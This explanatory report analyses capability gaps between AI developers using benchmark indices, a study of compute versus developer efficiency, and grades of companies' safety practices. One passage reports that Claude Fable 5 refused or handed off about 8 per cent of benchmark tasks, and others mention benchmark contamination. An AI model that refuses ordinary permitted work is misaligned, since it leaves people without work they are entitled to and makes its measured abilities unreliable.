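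The Arena leaderboard rates models by asking people to vote between their answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic leading in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503. xAI was 8 points behind, Google 9, OpenAI 22, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. By the formula used for chess ratings, Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek means that voters prefer its answer about 61 per cent of the time. A company choosing a chatbot might reasonably ignore a difference of that size. But few voters set long and difficult tasks, so someone estimating which model could first carry one out could not assume that the gap on such tasks is equally small.

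The lag of open models may have grown, though the evidence is weak. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14) since January 2023. The newer averages of four months and 8 points fall well inside those intervals. The gap also varied widely over the period covered by the older estimate. In 2024 Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, but the gap reopened that September when OpenAI released o1-mini.

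Epoch AI found that Chinese developers lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. That is twice the lag of open models over nearly the same period, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open. This is partly because Meta's models are open but not Chinese, so Llama's success in 2024 shortened only the open-model lag. Epoch AI also treated Chinese and American models as equal only if their scores were within 1 point, which is often stricter than the 5 per cent rule.

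In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and its published results seemed to put it level with the American leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from the first benchmark results, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools) and short coding problems, at which K3 is strong. Both lags measure how long ago American models reached K3's level. scaling01 also forecast how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier, with central estimates close to nine months for Moonshot and Z.ai.

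### Where the measurement goes wrong

The frontier consists of released models, so a developer that holds back its best model makes its rivals look closer than they are. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public, and its staff had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own scores into an estimated ECI of 161 for the model, with an interval from 158 to 166. If Mythos Preview counted, Anthropic would move from third place in the table to first, and Kimi K2.6 would be 9.4 points behind the leader. This problem is detectable when a developer reports results for a model that outsiders cannot test. Developers behind the frontier may have unreleased models too, so counting unreleased models could widen or narrow the gap.

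Safeguards on released models can also distort scores. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, refuses some requests or passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, so the score partly measured a different model.

Public benchmarks tend to understate how far behind trailing developers are. Developers can train on the questions, deliberately or because the questions leaked into their training data, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-model developers do more to raise their benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between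 the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Some of that difference may have other causes. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Closed developers may also have seen questions from the ARC-AGI tests when evaluators ran their models. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI account for four of the eight private benchmarks, so the ten-month estimate may be too high. The direction of the difference is more believable than its size, and Kimi K3's results are consistent with that direction. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but on FrontierMath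 it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Models that differ in capability get nearly the same score on a test that has become too easy. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.21, the formula above gives expected scores of 98.9 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the difficulty is 155, the expected scores are 33 and 71 per cent, although the gap in capability is 7.8 points in both cases. The ECI allows for difficulty, so easy tests distort it less than they distort a plain average of scores, but it needs enough hard benchmarks to tell the leaders apart. When several developers score above 90 per cent on a test, the differences between their scores are a poor measure of the gap in capability.

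A company's best model may also be far better than the one most of its customers use. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 Nano in the same month. They score 157.7 and 146.2 in Epoch AI's table, a difference of 11.5 points, which is larger than any gap between companies in the table above. The best model is the right one for judging what a developer can build, but judging what people get from its products requires knowing how much they use each model.

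Finally, a single score can hide strengths and weaknesses that matter for safety. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, and bases the cyber score partly on benchmarks that the general index leaves out. So a model that is six months behind overall may be more or less than six months behind at hacking. scaling01 notes that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered cyber, biological or chemical tasks. Those results therefore could not show how close the model was to the leaders on the abilities that safety frameworks most often cover.

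### Stating a gap

A usable statement of a capability gap answers five questions:

1. On what date, or over what period, did the gap hold?
2. Is it in points or in months, and what counts as having caught up?
3. Which kinds of task does it cover, and were the benchmarks public or private?
4. Does it compare only released models, and does it use each developer's best one?
5. How uncertain is it?

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best released models by an average of 8 ECI points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11) on general benchmarks, many of them public. The average lag was six months, or four months if an open model counts as level whenever the leader is not significantly better.

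## Finding what produces the capability gap

A developer can trail the frontier because it has less computing power than its rivals, uses it less efficiently, or had one model turn out badly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each cause matters, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

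The data included each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, was estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from.

### The four parts of a score

Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation

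ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score after a correction for guessing, c is training compute and β₀ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It allows for the fact that a score cannot pass 100 per cent, so an improvement worth many points in the middle of the range is worth few near the top. They estimated β_c at 0.789, which means that ten times as much compute lifts a model from 30 to about 49 per cent, or from 80 to about 90.

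The term δ depends on which of three periods a model came out in, and it captures techniques the whole field had adopted by then. The term ν is specific to each developer and captures whatever makes its models consistently better than their compute would predict, such as private techniques, better data, stronger engineers or an older model that can help train a new one. The term ε is specific to each model and captures everything else, including fine-tuning, specialisation and luck.

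Big developers also tend to use more compute, so how much variation compute appears to explain depends on whether it enters the calculation before or after the developer. A Shapley decomposition deals with this by averaging over every possible order. The table shows how much of the variation in log-odds each part explains.

| Models | Compute | Period and developer | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
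| All 809 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 from ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

The developer accounts for most of the middle column. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10 per cent of the differences, depending on the sample.

The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calculated how much each term contributed to their scores. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Between the two models, compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, which adds 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.9 to the log-odds. The log-odds rose by only 2.5 in total because the model-specific term fell. The calculation explains how the top score rose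 over two years, but it doesn't directly explain the gap between two developers at the same time.

### Efficiency between and within developers

A developer effect is easier to interpret as a *compute factor*, which is how many times as much compute a developer in the comparison group would need to get the same score. For an effect ν, the factor is 10^(ν/β_c). Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so its factor is 10^(1.407/0.789) = 10^1.78, or about 60.

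Seven of the ten major developers with their own estimate are also in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. The next table gives the compute factors for these seven. The range comes from moving the effect one standard error up or down while holding β_c at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (ν) | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 1.5–118 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 1.4–79 |
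| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 1.3–60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 3.9–12 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 2.1–11 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2 | 1.2–4.4 |

The study compares each named developer with a group of small developers, so its headline difference of up to 61 times, for Nvidia, is not a gap between rivals at the frontier. Among the named developers, the widest ratio is about 27, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show that any of them is more efficient than the other two, or even much more efficient than a small developer.

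Models from the same developer differ by more than that. With compute, period and developer accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a harder mathematics test, the ratio is 186.

One would expect such a spread from firms that try many things without knowing which will work. Pressing laggards to copy leaders would not remove it, since the leaders have it too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told The Irish Times of "hundreds of bottom-up projects" inside the company (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). But a good part of the 41 probably has other causes. A model tuned for coding may do badly on a general test without being a failed experiment, and ε also includes errors in the compute estimates.

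### How far to trust the decomposition

The study's compute figures are its least reliable numbers, and they matter most at the frontier. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model, though Epoch AI calls its own estimate speculative. If the true number for GPT-4.5 were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 2.1. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look less efficient than it is, and the study does find it unusually inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

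Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these outside estimates and concluded that compute was still the main driver. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, to which they assign 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI puts its successor, V3.2, at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of that. The estimates probably differ because DeepSeek builds *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One of Alibaba's, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. A formula that counts every parameter overstates the compute of such a model and makes its developer look inefficient, so DeepSeek's low factor in the table above may be an artefact of the formula.

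The correction also weakens the check itself. From Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3 the log-odds rose by about 1.8. With the study's figure, compute accounts for 1.5 of that rise, but with Epoch AI's figure for V3.2 it accounts for less than 0.6 at the same β_c. (The components in the study's own table for this check add up to 1.2, against a stated total of 2.5, so that table contains some error.)

The return to compute also seems to be lower for large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the major developers' larger models, β_c fell from 0.789 to 0.467. With the lower value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute up to GPT-4.5 accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the top score. Compute is still the largest single factor, but the data can't support an estimate nearly as precise as "80 to 90 per cent".

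The equation also assumes that a developer's techniques multiply its compute by the same amount at every scale. Some techniques, such as methods for keeping thousands of chips working together, may help only in very large training runs. The regression would attribute most of their benefit to compute, because only developers with enormous compute could use them.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, creates the opposite error. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that a much larger model wrote. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP but omits the compute that went into the larger model, so the larger model's contribution appears as efficiency. Import AI (2025) describes experiments in which distillation generally made the best use of compute when a teacher model already existed, though ordinary training overtook it with enough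 compute or data. If developers tune a model towards a particular benchmark, the regression counts the resulting gain as efficiency too.

The study's end date is a bigger limitation than its use of a single benchmark. Results on MATH Level 5 were similar, with compute's share at the frontier at about 75 per cent. But the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had data on how much compute they use to do this. When Mertens and colleagues put ten of them back in, frontier progress depended less on training compute. Reasoning models have since become central to the competition.

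No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by late 2026, but an earlier estimate supports one part of the result. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are roughly 20 months apart, which implies a halving about every seven months. The earlier estimate, based on 231 models and cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), put the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Thompson worked on both estimates. The earlier one does not test the share of compute at the frontier or the differences between developers.

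### Why some developers have more compute

Even if compute explains most of the capability gap, the gap could have come from selection or from a distortion. The difference in compute is a result of selection if investors give more money to developers whose models do well, and those developers then buy more chips. It is a distortion if something unrelated to merit determines who gets chips, such as poor access to capital, limited factory capacity or export rules.

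DeepSeek faces a barrier of this kind. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, its chief executive Liang Wenfeng told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang has an obvious reason to blame his supplier when explaining a lag to investors, but his account is consistent with Huawei's expected output of 750,000 chips for the year, which all Chinese AI companies have to share.

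American controls on chip exports to China are meant to create a chip shortage there. Their supporters defend them on grounds of national security, so they would not count the lost Chinese output as waste. The controls also don't work perfectly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand.

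xAI's lag needs another explanation. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training compute at more than seven times GPT-5's, yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 3 points higher on the ECI. xAI may have been less efficient, or it may have spent its compute on an approach that paid off less. Giving it more chips would not obviously have helped.

Going further would require knowing how much extra revenue each developer would earn from one more unit of compute, which is the quantity Hsieh and Klenow's method compares across firms. Nobody outside the companies can observe it, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Suppose two developers, whose last models used 4 × 10^24 and 66 × 10^24 FLOP, each receive another 10^24. By the study's equation, the smaller developer's benchmark log-odds rise by 0.789 × log₁₀(5/4) = 0.076, about 15 times the larger developer's rise of 0.005.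 But customers may pay far more for the best model than for a fairly good one, so the larger developer could still earn more from its smaller improvement.

Developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, and they rarely publish the split. Compute is scarce even at leading developers. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to executives for it, and people close to the company told The Irish Times that those working on anything other than language models often got too little or none. Both OpenAI and DeepSeek could evidently use more compute, but we can't tell from public data where it would be more useful.

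If compute flowed to the most efficient developers, those developers should be training the largest models. Mertens and colleagues found a slight tendency for more efficient developers to train smaller models, but it was not statistically significant, and some efficient developers may prefer to make small models. This indirect result is not good evidence of waste, but it also doesn't support the idea that selection has already directed compute to the most efficient developers.

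### How techniques reach rivals

A lagging developer can learn from a leader only if it can see what the leader did or hire someone who did it. Published papers are the most open route. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the rest of the field built on it.

In a more recent case, rivals checked a claim as well as copying it. In 2025 the start-up Thinking Machines published a post about on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a stronger model grades them step by step. The post claimed that this was 50 to 100 times as compute-efficient as the usual reinforcement learning. Outside researchers could test the claim only because the company had published the technique. They did so in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which pointed out that the post had not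 reported separate processor hours for each method.

Techniques also spread when people change employers. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* describes how Amazon acquired the robotics start-up Covariant and later put Pieter Abbeel, who joined through that deal, in charge of its frontier model research. Hiring people does not guarantee that a company will retain their knowledge. For example, Amazon closed another laboratory it had founded after acquiring the start-up Adept.

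Open weights let a developer skip the most expensive stage of training. *Models & labs*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI, lists a coding model that the American company Cognition built from an open Moonshot model. The practice is very common among smaller developers. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 models on one public leaderboard came from just 211 base models.

The most disputed route is training on a rival's outputs without its consent. In July 2026 senior American officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude and ChatGPT. Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from such training and how much from Moonshot's own work. A ban on the practice would slow Moonshot a great deal if most of that ability came from rivals' outputs, but very little otherwise.

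Developers can observe some of each other's results, which partly supports the view that their differences are useful search. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The compute it needed fell 50-fold in about two years, and techniques available to everyone contributed about as much to that reduction as techniques specific to one developer. So a lot of knowledge spreads, though a lot also stays private. Secrecy slows diffusion, but it also gives developers a reason to fund the search.

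It is unclear whether lagging AI developers are leaving known better methods unused. Nobody has tested this by giving a lagging developer the leader's methods and measuring the result, as Bloom and colleagues did with the Indian mills. DeepSeek's best-documented obstacle is a shortage of chips, which better information would not fix.

### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

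These are changes between models, and many happened inside one company. In the table Epoch AI published in July 2026, a series of OpenAI models leads from August 2025 onwards, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led.

Some changes are also too small to be sure of. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which put Anthropic first for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. After Epoch AI refitted the index, its July table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so they are best described as tied.

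Rank changes support different explanations for different gaps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close enough that one good model can change their order, as expected if firms are still searching. No Chinese developer has led since August 2025. That stability could reflect a barrier such as the chip shortage, or the leaders could simply be better.

### Catching up

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses Arena leaderboard ratings to test whether developers that are behind catch up. It compares each developer's gap to its best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with the developer's improvement in that category at its next release. A gap 10 points larger was followed by an improvement 4.8 points larger on average. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

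Luck could explain part of such a pattern, because a model with an unusually bad rating tends to be followed by a more typical one. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that measurement noise alone did not explain the result. But their method compares a developer with its own usual level in each category, so it mainly shows that developers repair their own weak spots, which they could do while staying behind overall.

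Their other evidence is more directly about the overall gap. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the 50th fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. At a 100-point gap, voters still prefer the weaker model's answer about 36 per cent of the time. Some developers also kept their specialities. Of 104 pairings of a developer and a category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. This suggests that ratings converged without every developer making the same kind of model.

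Lagging developers look further behind on the ECI than on Arena. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek itself said V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. But V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI in Epoch AI's July table, a level that GPT-5 had passed more than eight months before V4-Pro came out. Arena and the ECI can both be right, because few Arena voters set the hard tasks on which the leading models still do noticeably better.

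Laggards improve quickly, which counts against the strongest version of the inefficiency reading, that they are stuck. They have closed much of the gap on ordinary requests, but on harder tasks the leaders have improved about as fast, so the test is inconclusive there.

### Entry, retreat and restart

Many of today's leading developers are young. Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company 01.AI formed between 2021 and 2023, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a burst of new companies is the first stage of the search pattern that Gort and Klepper described.

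Many organisations were still developing frontier models in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, gives a concentration index of about 490 for these developers. The index is the sum of the squares of each developer's percentage share, so a single developer would score 10,000 and twenty developers of equal size would score 500. It measures how many organisations release models and gives little information about who can afford the largest training runs.

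The second stage should be a shakeout, but so far developers have mostly retreated and regrouped. Amazon released its first Nova models in December 2024. In 2026, after layoffs in the same division, it stopped active development of most of them and moved resources to Abbeel's group. That December it released Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI model and chip work, said the company had gone quiet because it "needed some time to retool", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

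It is not yet clear how well the restart worked. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* reports DeSantis as saying that Ergo beat the open models Amazon had tested it against but fell short of the latest closed ones. On one of Amazon's coding tests, Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* describes another set of coding results, published by Amazon, in which Ergo did better than Opus 5.5. Independent tests are needed to show which result is more typical.

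Meta also started again, building a new laboratory after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Muse Spark then brought it back to within about 7 points of the leader in Epoch AI's July table. Amazon, by contrast, absorbed Adept and Covariant. These cases are not a complete list, so they can't be used to calculate an exit rate, but they show that poor results can lead a company to close a laboratory or replace a team.

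Amazon and Meta could afford to start again because they have other profitable businesses. A start-up with the same results might have had to sell itself or close. Amazon also makes its own AI chips, so a chip shortage alone is unlikely to explain Nova's weak results.

Users have moved between developers more freely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated downloads of open models, and that developers outside the top 20 have since raised their share from 20 to over 50 per cent. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the traffic. Users clearly care about performance, but they don't insist on the best model. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open models had about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic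 in July 2026, although they trailed on the ECI. Open models are usually cheaper, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most users do.

The evidence for useful search is good on developers' entry but weak on their exit. New developers have been able to enter and grow, and users readily leave models that fall too far behind. But the large companies behind some of those models have kept competing because they can pay for another attempt.

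## Measuring the gap in safety practice

No single score tracks developers' safety practice the way the ECI tracks their models' capability, so researchers collect what developers publish, add what journalists and outside testers have found, and grade it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a wide range of practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but scored 12 of them in much finer detail. They did this for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

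### Documents, conduct and outcomes

"Safety practice" can mean what a company writes, what it does or what happens as a result, and these can differ within one company. Meta's written policy on whistleblowers got reasonable marks in the index, but Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests but, according to Stelling and colleagues, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

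A clean record is poor evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless developer may do little damage if its model is weak or has few users. A developer can also test a model thoroughly and still miss a flaw.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents. They excluded model cards and research papers because a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. The Future of Life Institute assesses documents, conduct and outcomes. Its safety frameworks domain covers documents. Its risk assessment domain covers the tests companies actually ran, though reviewers know about many of them only from the companies' own accounts. Its current harms domain covers outcomes, such as benchmark scores and reported incidents. The overall grade averages these domains, so two companies can get the same grade for different reasons.

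### Nine companies in six domains

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

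| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
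| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed this summer edition on its website as the current one.

Grades differ most on governance, where they range from B to F. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The companies also differ on information sharing, where only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a description of how its models should behave. Much of the difference in grades on safety frameworks is between companies that have a framework and companies that don't.

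Every company does badly on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or surpass people. The best grade is D+, and six companies get an F. Some failings in risk assessment are also nearly universal. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Laggards could therefore catch up with the leaders and still lack these practices.

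Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the previous edition, in December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of that edition, described a growing divide between those three and the other five companies it covered. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Z.ai slipped from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Most of the other five therefore did not catch up, although half a year is a short time to do so.

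Changes in the measurement may explain part of this movement. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. xAI got an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, so reviewers had less information about the company.

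Letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba, at 0.88 and 0.87, are effectively tied.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for instance, is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Scores run from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if its treatment is exemplary. A company gets less credit for writing that it "may" do something than that it "will". Each criterion has a weight, and the criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally.

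Anthropic (34 per cent) and OpenAI (33) scored highest, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24. Meta got 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The standard is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced.

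The study understates how much developers differ because it leaves out those without a framework. If the eight such developers that Stelling and colleagues name each scored zero, the median would drop from 18 to 10.5 per cent.

### The peer ceiling

The *peer ceiling* is the score a developer would get if it adopted the best commitment any developer has made on each criterion. Suppose three developers have the following percentage scores on three equally weighted criteria.

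| Developer | Rule for halting development | Outside audit | Channel for staff concerns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| **Peer ceiling** | **75** | **90** | **75** | **80** |

The ceiling is the average of the highest scores in each column, (75 + 90 + 75) / 3 = 80. No developer scores above 50 overall, because each neglects something that another does well. Even C, the weakest, has the best channel for staff concerns.

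The ceiling for the 12 real frameworks is 54 per cent, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score. The next table breaks it down by dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
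| Risk identification | Which risks the developer looks for, and how | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and what triggers a response | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Developers could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. G42 promises an annual outside audit, and OpenAI gives a board committee the power to review safety decisions, but most frameworks contain neither. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may be a failure to adopt mature practices.

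Developers would gain less from copying each other's risk analysis. None states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. Stelling and colleagues think the necessary methods may not exist yet. The governance gap therefore looks more like inefficiency, while the weakness of even the best risk analysis looks more like a search that has not yet succeeded.

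The peer ceiling is weaker evidence than the Indian textile experiment, because it shows only that some company was willing to write a commitment down. Nobody has tested whether the best commitments would work together or at other companies.

The ceiling also tends to be too high, because the highest of 12 scores is more likely than the others to include an error in the company's favour. Suppose all 12 developers deserve 25 per cent on a criterion, and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting 50 by mistake. The probability that at least one gets 50 is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent, in which case the ceiling for that criterion doubles. Two further researchers checked every score for consistency, which should make such errors rarer.

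### Testing the scores

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders might learn from those companies. But a company whose models are too weak to be dangerous can promise drastic measures in its documents without expecting to have to take them.

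G42 scored 90 per cent for both its audits and its risk committee. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. Their method gives credit for a commitment whatever its quality, so a company can score well on a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

The order at the top depends on the weights. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 per cent to 29, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the results, because Stelling and colleagues published the weights and their reasons for all 780 scores.

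Outsiders can't check the index in the same way. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A company's C might mean that the reviewers agreed on a C or that they split between B and D.

Some of the index's indicators reward cooperation with the institute. Of the ten information-sharing indicators, one gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. If the ten counted equally, going from F to A on both would raise a company's overall score by 0.13 points. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, but it is much smaller than the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

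Not answering the survey may lower a company's score more through indirect effects. The five companies that answered are the top five in the ranking. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, but the answers also give reviewers evidence in other domains. For instance, Meta and Google DeepMind used the survey to share details of whistleblowing arrangements that they had not fully published.

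Mistral was one of the four that did not answer, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute had tried "many, many times" to reach the company, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's complaint that the index does not suit how it develops models is partly fair. One indicator rewards companies for stopping users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training a model further), and a developer can hardly prevent this once anyone can download the model. But a developer of open models can still publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai also releases open models, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

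National law also affects the scores. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises and follow more official rules than American ones. The institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to this regulatory environment. An official who wants to know what these companies do voluntarily would have to separate that from what the law requires.

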